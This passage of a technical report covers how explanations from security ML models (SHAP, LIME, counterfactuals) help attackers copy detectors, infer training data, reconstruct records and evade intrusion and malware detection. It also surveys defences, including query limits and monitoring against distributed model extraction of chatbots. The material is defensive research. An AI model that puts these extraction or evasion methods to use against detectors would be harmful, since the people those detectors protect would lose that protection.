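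In 2025, Khouna and colleagues used this idea to attack whole models, recovering decision trees and random forests exactly, in many cases with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method. The attack requires locally optimal counterfactuals, meaning that no smaller change nearby would also flip the decision. If a service returns rougher counterfactuals, exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. The result matters for security because many malware and intrusion detectors are built from trees, although the experiments used other tabular data.

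Neural networks and logistic regressions don't have such neat cut-offs, but counterfactuals still help an attacker copy them. In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to train a copy of a model for census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Returning several different counterfactuals for each input made copying easier. This leaves vendors with a trade-off, because a choice of counterfactuals is also more useful to honest users.

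Kuppa and Le-Khac's experiment is the most relevant to detectors. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on security data. According to Nadeem and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute on the model's known predictions and explanations. The counterfactuals supply extra examples from the other class, which an attacker might otherwise struggle to collect. In the tests, these substitutes were better copies than those trained on predictions alone. This is direct evidence that counterfactuals from a security model can help an attacker copy it, but it comes from a single 2021 study and doesn't show how much they would help against a current commercial product.

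LIME and SHAP explanations can help an attacker who is copying a model choose what to query next. Oksuz and colleagues used the features these explainers ranked highly to search for inputs near the decision boundary. They made a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer data with 100 queries. More complex decision trees required more varied starting data, and pixel-by-pixel explanations of images didn't help.

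Counts like "100 queries" can understate how many model scores these attacks draw on. The service scores many artificial inputs to produce one LIME explanation. Yadav and colleagues used 300 inputs per explanation in their proof system, and at that rate 100 explanations summarise 30,000 scores. Vendors that limit requests should consider that a request for an explanation can reveal more than a request for a score.

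**Two experiments on the electricity grid** don't show that the detector's own explanations leak information. Sánchez Collado also presents the attack on the Siemens replay detector, described earlier as a poisoning attack, as model stealing, but the explanations used in it come only from the attacker's own copy of the detector. The dissertation doesn't measure how often the copy agrees with the original, so the only sign that the copy was good enough is that the attack lowered the detector's accuracy.

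In the other experiment, using explanations made it harder for an attacker to smuggle the model's stolen files out of the network. The detector converts network traffic into small greyscale images, which analysts share with other organisations, and the attacker hides the stolen data in those images. Sánchez Collado tried using Integrated Gradients and SHAP to choose where to hide it. This worked badly because the attacker also had to record each chosen position, which took 32 bits for every hidden bit. Hiding two characters this way reduced a random forest's accuracy on images of normal traffic to 84%. A method that didn't use explanations hid 1,000 characters per image with almost no effect on accuracy.

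### Finding out what was in the training data

A model often behaves differently on records it was trained on, and may be more confident about them than about similar new ones. Explanations can expose this difference because their values tend to depend on how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary. In 2021, Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the variance of a gradient explanation (how widely its values are spread) to help distinguish training records from others. Oksuz and colleagues note that the leak varied with the number of features and classes and with overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises details of its training data.

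A security model's training records may include customers' files or network traffic. A criminal might also want to know whether a vendor has already trained its model on a particular malware sample. Kuppa and Le-Khac tested membership inference with counterfactuals on security models and found that it worked. However, they don't report how well the attack performs at a very low false-positive rate, a measure researchers now consider essential.

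An attack can look weak on average and still identify a few people with near certainty, or look strong and be of little practical use. In 2023, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance from each record to its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. Their best-known result on credit data has an AUC of 0.679. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher suspicion score than a random outsider, so guessing would score 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of training records.

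Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, 100 of which were in the training data. At that threshold, the attack correctly flags about 5 training records and wrongly flags 99 others, so if the attacker has no other information, about 95% of the flagged records would be wrong. If half the candidates were training records, about 84% of the flagged records would be correct. The danger therefore depends on how well the attacker can narrow down the candidates beforehand.

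Several of Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests on census and diabetes data gave results close to random guessing. A service that returns counterfactuals doesn't necessarily reveal its training data. Whether it does depends on the model, the data and how the program generates counterfactuals.

Other results are stronger. Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931, and identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of images from outside the training set. As noted earlier, the explanations don't account for all of this success. In a 2026 experiment on recordings of brain activity, Ezzeddine and colleagues reported that adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. This comparison comes closer to measuring Δ, but brain recordings are very different from malware.

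A vendor can also reveal which records were in the training data by publishing a simple model that approximates the whole detector. Naretto and colleagues found in 2022 that such an approximation can reveal more about the training data than the original model does. Even a small decision tree can memorise details of individual records if it overfits.

### Reconstructing the record behind a report

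Model inversion can expose a person whose data the vendor never used for training, because the attacker needs only an explanation report about that person. In 2022, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on machine-learning services from Google and Microsoft and on IBM's explanation software. The attacker practised on invented records, then estimated another person's private features from their Shapley values.

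The method extends the phishing calculation to models whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack reconstructed features more reliably when they mattered more to the model. The linear example shows why, since a feature's value affects the explanation more when its weight is larger, and not at all when its weight is zero. The experiment shows that the attack can work on the approximate values that commercial software returns, but the services have changed since 2022, so it doesn't show whether the current versions are vulnerable. Exact recovery requires more favourable conditions. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that it is possible for linear regression with exact Shapley values, as in the four-feature model.

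Deleting a sensitive feature from a model's inputs may not stop explanations from revealing it. Duddu and Boutet (2022) found that explanations could reveal a person's race or sex even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it. Similarly, a detector in a SOC might not record an employee's department, but an attacker could still infer it from the employee's software and servers shown in the explanation of an alert.

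Some explanation reports reveal the input data without any need for inversion. The SHAP and LIME tables that Nadeem and colleagues produced for network connections list each feature's actual value beside its contribution. One table shows that a connection went to port 80 and that the source sent 186 bytes. Including these values is sensible, because an analyst can do little with a contribution of −0.1756 without knowing the number of bytes, but it also lets anyone who steals the report read the record.

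### Evading intrusion detectors

Attackers can also learn what to disguise from explanations, most directly from counterfactuals. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents a program that generates a similar version of a connection flagged as an attack, which the detector would classify as normal. The program also condenses many such examples into rules, which list the features and cut-offs that separate a group of attacks from harmless traffic. Defenders can use these rules to block attacks, but an attacker who obtained them would know which values the detector classifies as harmless.

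Knowing which features a detector relies on helps an attacker only if the attacker can change them. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rates the features of network traffic by how easily an attacker can manipulate them. Changing some features would stop the attack from working or make the traffic invalid, so a ranked list of features is of little use against a detector that relies mainly on such features. In the paper's tests, detectors that ignored the most easily manipulated features still performed well.

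*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation-guided evasion on a neural network that examines the first ten packets of a connection. The network uses six properties of each packet, such as its length and direction, for a total of 60 inputs. Its F1 score on unaltered traffic was 99.96%. In SHAP values computed for 100 malicious connections, "time to live" accounted for more than 40% of the total importance. Changing one highly ranked input got 94% of malicious connections past the detector, compared with 54% for changing inputs at random.

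The 40-point gap probably overstates how much the explanations helped the attacker. The guided attack could try up to three inputs per connection and worked through each one's permitted range in small steps. The random attack could also try three inputs but changed each one only once, so some of its failures may have come from choosing the wrong value rather than the wrong input. A fairer test would give both attacks the same search and vary only how they choose the inputs.

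The random result is worrying in itself. A detector that made almost no mistakes in ordinary testing missed more than half of the attacks after small changes chosen without using any explanations, so withholding explanations wouldn't have fixed that weakness.

Sánchez Collado tested evasion on a detector for Modbus, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange readings and commands. The attacker knew everything about the system and altered the two features that ranked highest in the explanations. The detector consisted of a random forest and a support vector machine, which here separates the two classes with a weighted sum. The table shows the share of attack records each model caught.

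| Attack | Support vector machine, before | After | Random forest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the equipment with requests | 94.8% | 0% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Altering data in transit | 88.9% | 0% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Intercepting traffic | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 0% |

The changes hid almost all the flooding attacks, but they made the random forest better at detecting altered data. Neither model had detected interception well before the changes.

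Sánchez Collado then applied changes of the same size to every possible pair of features. Changing the pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage, which is good evidence that the explanation identified a real weakness. But six features form only 15 pairs, and an attacker with full knowledge could try them all in private. The explanation would save more work on a detector with thousands of features.

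**Valid traffic.** The Modbus experiment altered feature values but didn't produce working network traffic. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much this kind of shortcut can affect an attack's success rate. They attacked a neural network using FGSM and PGD, without using explanations, then corrected the altered records to obey certain rules, such as that the largest packet in a connection can't be smaller than the average one. At one setting, the corrections reduced FGSM's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%.

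More than half the altered records therefore still evaded detection. A real attacker's success rate could be higher, because an attacker who takes the rules into account from the start might do better than one whose changes are corrected afterwards. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave this to future work. The rate could also be lower, because a record can obey all these rules and still be impossible to produce with real packets.

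*Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025) provides more realistic evidence. Its attacks use explanations but don't require access to the detector's internals, and the researchers tested them against several detectors in a real network environment. They report high evasion rates and say that the traffic remained malicious. This suggests that explanation-guided evasion can work outside the laboratory, but the evasion rates alone don't show how much the explanations helped.

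Nadeem and colleagues describe an early attack on a neural-network malware detector. Demetrio and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a few bytes in a program's header that affected the detector's decision, and changing those bytes was enough to evade it.

### Cylance and Proofpoint in 2019

Two commercial products leaked information that helped researchers evade them, and both cases now belong to history. Neither product gave away a full explanation.

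Researchers bypassed the Cylance malware detector after switching on its verbose logging. According to MITRE ATLAS, the log exposed the product's scoring and how it combined several models. The researchers still had to work out which attributes of a file improved its score, because the log didn't list the reasons for it. They also discovered a second model that could override the main one by rating a file as safe. A feature attribution for the main model alone wouldn't have revealed this override.

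The second is Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for malicious and unwanted email. The public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 covers versions up to September 2019. The product exposed only its scores, which it wrote into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An attacker could collect these scores to train a copy of the classifier, study the copy to work out an explanation for the scores, and write emails that would score better.

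| | Cylance | Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What the product exposed | Scores and details of how it combined models | Scores |
| Where | A log on a computer running the product | Email headers |
| What the attacker still had to find out | Which attributes changed the score | How the classifier worked, by copying it |

These cases are good evidence that leaked scores can be enough to defeat a commercial detector, but they don't show how much harm a SHAP list or a counterfactual would have added. Where attackers can already see scores, the added harm may be small, as it was for the attacker who needed five phishing links instead of one.

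### Attackers who compute their own explanations

A common objection to keeping explanations secret is that a determined attacker can produce them anyway, and the Proofpoint case supports this. Severi and colleagues' poisoning attack still worked when the attacker computed SHAP values on a substitute model. The attacker in the Siemens experiment had no access to the detector's explanations either. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) describes a way to bypass an intrusion detector using only indirect observations and very little interaction with it.

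The objection to withholding explanations is strongest for evasion. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can query it freely, and two detectors trained on similar data often rely on similar features. Withholding the explanation therefore hinders honest analysts more than it hinders such an attacker.

The objection is only partly right for model extraction. An attacker has to build a substitute before explaining it, and the vendor's explanations can make building it much easier. An attacker can find a counterfactual for the phishing tree without the vendor's help, but needs 10 queries instead of one. Oksuz and colleagues cite image experiments in which explanations that attackers derived themselves kept part of the advantage of genuine ones. Withholding explanations can therefore slow an attacker down, particularly if the service returns only verdicts and limits the number of queries.

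The objection is weakest for model inversion. To compute the explanation of a colleague's link, an attacker would normally need the link itself, which would leave nothing to reconstruct. In a partial exception, Zhao and colleagues (2021) improved the reconstruction of private pictures by having a program estimate the missing explanation, but the attacker still needed the model's prediction for each picture. A stolen report containing Shapley values gives the attacker information about the employee's data that may not be available elsewhere, even to an attacker with a perfect copy of the detector.

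## Controlling who can query, read and change the system

Stealing stored reports and querying the detector through a customer's account are separate attacks, and an attacker can do either without the other. A single "access" permission would also give most people more than their work requires. The owner should therefore grant five rights separately: querying the model, seeing an explanation, reading stored reports, changing the reference data and replacing the model.

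### Who needs which permission

Suppose a security company runs the four-feature phishing detector for other businesses. It licenses the model from a vendor, its own engineers maintain it, and each customer's mail gateway submits links automatically. The company could start with these permissions:

| Role | Query the model | See an explanation | Read stored reports | Change reference data | Replace the model |
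|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes, up to a limit | For assigned alerts | For assigned cases | No | No |
| Model engineer | With test links | For test links | Only by temporary permission | Propose | Propose |
| Auditor | With the auditor's own links | Yes, in full | A sample, during the audit | No | No |
| Customer | With its own links | In brief | Its own | No | No |
| Vendor | No | No | No | No | Deliver a signed version |
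| Automated service | Yes, in bulk | No | No, but it can add new ones | No | No |

The mail gateway submits far more links than any other user, but it needs only a decision on whether to block each one. Giving it explanations would help only an intruder who takes it over. The auditor sees full explanations but can't edit the reference data, because a dishonest auditor could falsify the explanations by changing that data.

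In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people to it. This is easy to manage, but if the analyst role can read tickets, every analyst can read every customer's tickets, and so can a thief with one stolen login. Attribute-based access control instead checks facts about the person, the record and the request each time. For example:

allow if role = analyst, and analyst's team = customer's team, and case = open, and device = company laptop

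If the company divides 200 customers equally among ten teams, the team condition alone limits one stolen login to 20 customers' reports instead of all 200. But the rule works only if the attributes are correct. An intruder who can edit the list of teams can get into any report, so the list needs as much protection as the reports.

Either method can implement least privilege, which means each account has only the permissions its work requires, and only for as long as it needs them. An engineer investigating a false alarm might get access to one customer's reports for a day. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, so the company should regularly remove those that nobody has used for months. If an analyst's account opens reports from unrelated cases, a rule may be too broad or someone may have stolen the login.

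The company can require two people to change the model or reference data. One engineer submits the new file, a second person examines and approves it, and the software installs only a file with the approved hash. Without the hash check, the first engineer could swap the file after approval. The two-person rule stops a single malicious employee or stolen account. It fails if the two people collude, if one person controls both accounts, or if the second person approves everything without looking. Someone who only glances at new reference data could easily miss that the share of young domains has risen from 20% to 80%. If the running model's hash doesn't match any approved hash, someone has bypassed the process.

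These controls are standard in computer security, but there is little evidence of how well they protect explanations. Oksuz and colleagues list access control for explanation reports as a proposal, but cite experiments for most of the other defences they compare.

### How much of the explanation to show

The company also has to decide how detailed each explanation should be. For the young, unencrypted site from the earlier example, it could choose among four levels:

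| Level | What appears on the screen | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Full values | Young domain 1.6, no trusted certificate 0.75, no HTTPS 0.7, short address −0.2 | Auditor, senior analyst |
| Ranked features | Young domain, no trusted certificate, no HTTPS | Analyst |
| Coarse category | "Suspicious domain registration" | Customer |
| None | "Blocked" | Mail gateway |

Removing the numbers protects the model's weights better than it protects the record. Without the value 1.6, an attacker can no longer calculate that the weight for "young domain" is 2.0. But each feature in this model raises the score at one of its values and lowers it at the other. A thief who knows the model can therefore still work out the whole record from a stolen report that lists every feature that raised the score. The three listed reasons reveal three features, and the absence of "long URL" shows that the address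 was short. Showing only the top two reasons would hide the length of the address and whether the site used HTTPS.

Luo and colleagues, who reconstructed private features from commercial services' Shapley values, found similar results on larger models. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), a later public version of their paper, they rounded each feature's Shapley values to 5, 10 or 20 levels. The rounding barely hindered an attacker who had similar records to practise on, though it did hinder one without them. When they released only *k* of the *n* values, the attacker could recover only *k* features, but did so about as accurately as before. None of these tests used security data.

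A shorter explanation also does little against evasion. "Suspicious domain registration" is enough to tell a phisher to wait until the domain is older.

Analysts may have little need for the numbers in explanations. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Analysts sorting new alerts wanted a short summary, concrete evidence such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions in live work. Threat hunters, who investigate the most complicated cases, needed details of the model's reasoning. The paper proposes CORTEX, a design that adjusts explanations to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. Its access controller withholds details that the role isn't permitted to see.

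But analysts also wanted context, such as similar past incidents and the affected employee's role. Such context can reveal more about a person than a Shapley value does, so a tool that hides the numbers and adds context may leak more overall. Hiding too much evidence is also risky, because analysts need some way to check an explanation. Participants were willing to accept less accurate tools if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which suggests that a plausible false explanation could mislead them. The company could show ranked features by default and let analysts request the full values for a single alert if they record a reason.

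The study is better evidence of what analysts say they want than of how they perform with less detail. Only four of the interviewees were threat hunters or senior analysts.

### Query limits

A query limit slows down attacks that need many queries. In the experiment on handwritten digits, an attack using 1,000 labels and one using ten gradients produced equally accurate copies. If an account can make 100 queries a day, the first attack takes ten days, which gives the company time to notice, but the second finishes at once.

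The company could instead limit how much information each account gets per day. If an account has 100 units a day, and a label uses one unit and a gradient uses 100, both attacks take ten days. Counterfactuals should also use many units. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), an attacker needed 50 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with a credit-scoring model 80% of the time, and more than 1,000 without them.

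A limit must also allow ordinary work. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts per SOC per day, 62% of which analysts ignore. The mail gateway therefore needs a high limit for decisions, but the tool can wait to explain an alert until an analyst opens it. Analysts would then need about 1,460 explanations a day, or just under 100 each for a team of 15.

**Attackers with many accounts.** Limits on individual accounts fail when an attacker has many of them. An attacker with 100 accounts can run the attack that needs 1,000 labels by making ten queries from each, and can finish on the first day. This happens in practice, at least to language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to its models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 at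 the same time. A company that sells a malware detector only to verified businesses is less exposed, but criminals sometimes pose as real companies to buy security products, so the company should set a total limit for each customer as well as for each account.

Every person and automated service should have a separate account. If five analysts share one, nobody can tell from the log who requested an explanation, and one analyst can use up the whole team's request limit.

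**Looking for suspicious queries.** Some defences examine what an account asks instead of how often. PRADA, for example, measures the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm if they don't follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA against two attacks that copy a model using invented inputs. In one attack, PRADA caught 84% of the 200 queries when they came from one account, but none when they were spread over 100 accounts.

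Schwarzer and colleagues' program, FlowGuard, ignores which account a query comes from and blocks any input that looks unlikely compared with legitimate data. It caught 96.5% of the queries in one of two attacks and all of them in the other, however many accounts they came from, but it blocked 17% of legitimate queries. They designed it for intrusion detectors on the electricity grid but tested it only on photographs, with one run per condition, and against attackers who had no real data.

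Blocking unusual inputs is especially problematic in security, because a new kind of attack may also look unlike anything in the training data. A detector that does not examine such an attack would be worse than one that leaks a little information. It is safer to return a decision for unusual inputs but withhold the explanation until a person has looked at the request.

A third approach is to look for groups of accounts with related queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, developed such a monitor using a million real messages to a chatbot. In later weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns run from 50 accounts 86% to 100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that checked accounts individually caught almost none. If the attacker mixed in ordinary messages, the best version caught the campaign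 in 50% to 96% of weeks.

However, the 50 accounts were at least 14% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that was sensitive enough without raising too many false alarms. The monitor also can't distinguish copying from other coordinated activity. Harmless users who tested the chatbot with a standard set of questions from several accounts triggered the monitor in about 80% of weeks. SOC analysts investigating the same phishing campaign might look just as suspicious. An alarm therefore justifies checking who owns the accounts, but not suspending them automatically.

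### Altering explanations before release

A service can also alter its explanations to give an attacker less useful information. Three simple ways to do this are clipping extreme values to a limit, masking small values by setting them to zero, and adding random noise. The table shows these steps applied to the phishing link, with a clipping limit of 1.0 and a masking cut-off of 0.3, and the weight that an attacker would calculate from the result.

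| Feature | Original value | After clipping and masking | After noise | Weight the attacker calculates | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 2.0 |
| No HTTPS | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Long URL | −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Trusted certificate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −1.70 | −1.5 |

The order of the reasons hasn't changed, so an analyst loses little. The weights the attacker gets are wrong, though some only slightly. As with XRand's swaps, the noise must stay the same when someone repeats a request, and the company should keep the original explanation for its auditors. The altered values no longer add up to 2.85, so a check of the total would suggest tampering.

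Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (*DeepLeak*, 2026) used these steps against membership inference, testing 15 explainers on three image datasets. For explainers with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, their program searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, it clipped and masked the explanations and added noise to them. They measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images, and report that their methods reduced this share by 46.5% to 95%.

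Some individual results fall outside that range. For LIME on one dataset, the share dropped from 10.26% to 0.12%, a reduction of almost 99%. With Anchors, an explainer that produces if-then rules, the attacker could still identify 20% of the training images in another dataset.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explainer that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score, so the figure doesn't show that a person could still use the explanations. The methods also have no mathematical guarantee, and the program chose its settings using the same kind of attack used to measure the result, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

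Other alterations to explanations have failed to make models harder to copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan and colleagues slightly changed the explanations of image classifiers. The accuracy of the attack changed by only 0.49 percentage points on one dataset and 0.65 on another, so the altered explanations still contained what the attacker needed.

Protecting only a model's confidence scores doesn't work either. MemGuard adds noise to the scores to disrupt membership inference, but it doesn't change the explanations. Liu and colleagues used the explanations to attack an image classifier protected by MemGuard and reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, where guessing gives 0.5. A company that returns both scores and explanations has to test what an attacker can learn from the two together.

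**Differential privacy.** Differential privacy, which XRand borrowed for its altered explanations, can give a guarantee, whereas the methods above are adjustments that seem to work in tests. The usual version for training, DP-SGD, limits how much any one record can influence each update to the model and adds noise, so the finished model is nearly the same whether or not that record was in the training data. Explanations computed from this model alone reveal no more about the training records than the guarantee allows. If SHAP also uses private reference data, that data needs its own protection.

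The guarantee doesn't cover the model itself, which an attacker can still copy, or the record being explained. Luo and colleagues point out that protecting that record in the same way would require nearly indistinguishable explanations for any two inputs. The phishing detector would then give much the same reasons for a dangerous link as for a harmless one.

DP-SGD can also make a model less accurate. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison, the models lost between 2.5% and 10% of their usefulness. Neither DP-SGD nor the team's own method consistently leaked less than the other. On traffic signs, for example, an attacker using LIME explanations identified 18.47% of the training images when the model used DP-SGD and 0.13% when it used the team's method, but DP-SGD leaked less with several other explainers.

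*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) combined DP-SGD with active learning, which trains the model on a small selection of the most informative records. Records that the developer leaves out can't leak. According to Oksuz and colleagues, differential privacy reduced the leakage in these experiments but made the models less useful. A vendor should be careful with the selection step, because active learning favours records that are difficult for the model, and several studies have found that these records leak the most.

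**Private counterfactuals** come from a program trained with differential privacy, so they are less likely to resemble real training records. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* tested whether they also make a model harder to copy. On credit data, with 50 to 200 queries, the copy agreed with the original 83% to 87% of the time when the service returned ordinary counterfactuals and 60% to 75% when it returned private ones, which is close to the result with no counterfactuals. Results were similar for card fraud and house prices. The privacy guarantee covers only the training records, so the protection against copying is a side effect that a more skilful attacker might overcome.

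| Defence | Asset it is meant to protect | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, masking, noise or safer settings | Training records | 46.5–95% less leakage | Images |
| Small changes to explanations | Model | Attack accuracy changed by under one point | Images |
| MemGuard | Training records | Failed when the service also returned explanations | Images |
| DP-SGD | Training records | Mathematical guarantee, with some loss of usefulness | Images, brain activity |
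| Private counterfactuals | Model, and the generator's training records | Copying about as hard as without counterfactuals | Credit, fraud, housing |
| Rounded Shapley values | Explained record | Little effect on an attacker with similar data | Data about people |

This table includes no tests on malware or network traffic. Explanation quality may also conflict with privacy in general. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that higher-quality feature attributions can leak more information.

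### Changing the features a detector relies on

A defender can keep changing which features matter instead of hiding them. This is the idea behind moving-target defence, in which a system repeatedly changes its settings so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

Sánchez Collado tried this on detectors for Modbus, the industrial protocol from the earlier evasion experiment. Each Modbus message contains a device address, and the random forest relied on it heavily. In the defence, a gateway would give the device a new random address for every connection and translate it back before forwarding the message. The attacker could then no longer count on a particular address looking harmless to the detector.

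| Model | Accuracy with fixed addresses | Accuracy with random addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 99% | 95% |
| Isolation Forest | 87% | 47% |
| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% |

The last two models learn normal traffic patterns without labelled attacks, and random addresses made them much worse. An operator would notice a sudden change in their accuracy on known traffic. The first two still performed well, and most versions that used only two features became more accurate.

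The average size of the address's SHAP value fell from 0.021 to 0.019, a smaller change than Sánchez Collado suggests in writing that the detector's reliance on the address "collapses". The address remained the most important feature. The length of the message's contents became much more important, with its average rising from 0.002 to 0.014.

The defence didn't stop an attacker who designed messages to fool the detector. Under that attack, the support vector machine's accuracy dropped to 0% and the random forest's to 13%. Sánchez Collado concludes that moving-target defence needs to be combined with other measures, such as adversarial training. A real gateway would also add some delay, and its failure could cut off the equipment behind it. The experiment is direct evidence from network security, but it shows only a modest benefit.

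### Protecting stored reports

Query limits and altered explanations don't protect reports that are already in the ticket system. Encryption makes a stolen disk or database copy unreadable, provided the key is stored elsewhere. It doesn't stop a thief who logs in as an analyst, because the console decrypts the reports for anyone with permission to read them.

The company can also limit how many explanations a thief could copy by deleting old ones. At 1,460 explanations a day, a year's worth is about 533,000 and a month's worth is about 44,000. But investigators sometimes discover an intrusion months after it began and need the old alerts. A compromise is to delete each explanation after a month but keep the decision, the model version and the explainer's settings. An investigator can then recalculate the explanation if the original file still exists.

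**Audit records** should show who opened which report, when and at what level of detail, as well as every change to permissions, reference data or the model. They shouldn't contain the explanations themselves, or the log becomes a second store of sensitive reports. A hash of each explanation is enough to prove later that nobody has altered it. But an ordinary hash can reveal the explanation if only a few explanations are possible. The phishing model has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone who knows the model could hash all 16 explanations and find the match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this.

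**Tamper-evident logs.** A malicious administrator might edit the log to hide what happened. To make this detectable, the logging program can link the entries in a chain:

hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Each hash depends on the previous one. Suppose entry 2 records that an analyst changed the order of the reasons in a ticket. If someone deletes or rewrites that entry, h₂ and every later hash will no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the program should regularly sign the latest hash and send it to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as the auditor. Without detection, the administrator can then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy, which is at most an hour of records if the auditor receives a copy every hour. If the copies stop arriving, the auditor should find out why.

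The chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the program wrote them, and it can't reveal an action that the program never recorded.

Some proposals store audit records or explanations on a blockchain, a log that several organisations copy and extend by agreement. No single organisation can then rewrite the history or show different versions to different people, as long as enough of the others are honest. This could help a vendor and customers who don't trust one another. But if one company runs all the computers, its administrator can still rewrite everything, so the blockchain gives almost no more protection than an ordinary signed log.

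A blockchain is also slower and more complicated, and its permanence is a disadvantage for private data. The company can't delete an explanation after a month if ten other organisations have permanent copies, so it should put only keyed hashes on the chain. In most cases, the vendor could instead send the same signed hash to its customers and the auditor every hour, and they could compare what they receive. This provides much of the same protection and costs much less.

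### Matching the controls to the way explanations get out

Attackers can obtain explanations in five ways, and Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that covers them all. The table lists suitable controls for each way and shows which ones researchers have tested and which they have only recommended.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Controls with test results | Controls that rest on recommendations |
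|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | Altered explanations, private counterfactuals, detection of suspicious queries | Less detail for some roles, higher charges for explanations |
| The attacker derives it from decisions | Detection of suspicious queries | Fewer or less precise scores |
| It leaks from another user | Rounding or leaving out Shapley values, with limited success | Encryption, access rules, short retention, audit records |
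| The attacker has privileged access | DP-SGD, for the training records only | Least privilege, two-person approval |
| The owner releases a global model | None specific to this route | A privacy test before release, since nobody can recall the model afterwards |

A control that has only been recommended isn't necessarily weaker than one that has been tested. Encryption, for example, has a much better record in general than most of the altered explanations, and it protects a stolen disk in the same way whatever data the disk holds. Altered explanations need testing more urgently because attackers can adapt to them in ways that are hard to predict.

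### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Official guidance supports most of the ordinary access controls. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes least privilege, approval by two people, and cryptographic protection of audit records. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends role-based or, preferably, attribute-based access control for AI models, the latter where feasible.

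Under the British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should control access to their models, data and query services, for example by limiting the rate of queries, and operators should log what users do. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its technical specification TS 104 223 (2025) on the code. These documents deal mainly with models, data and logs, so a company still has to decide how much of an explanation each role should see.

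The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. They must keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and resist attacks such as data poisoning. Sánchez Collado expects the Act to make explanations more common in critical infrastructure, where auditors and outside contractors may then see them, creating more opportunities for leaks.

However, most security tools probably fall outside this category. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. But recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but aren't binding rules. Even so, this one strongly suggests that a phishing filter or malware detector isn't high-risk merely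 because a power company uses it.

Because the recital is limited by the word "solely", the owner of an intrusion detector can't safely rely on it if the detector also shuts down machinery to prevent physical harm. A tool that detects dishonest employees could also be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

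A security tool outside the high-risk category must still comply with other laws. Explanation reports about identifiable employees are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires the company to secure the reports and delete them when it no longer needs them. Ezzeddine and colleagues add that the model itself is more likely to count as personal data if an attacker can find out whose records were in the training data.

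## Protecting explanations written by language models

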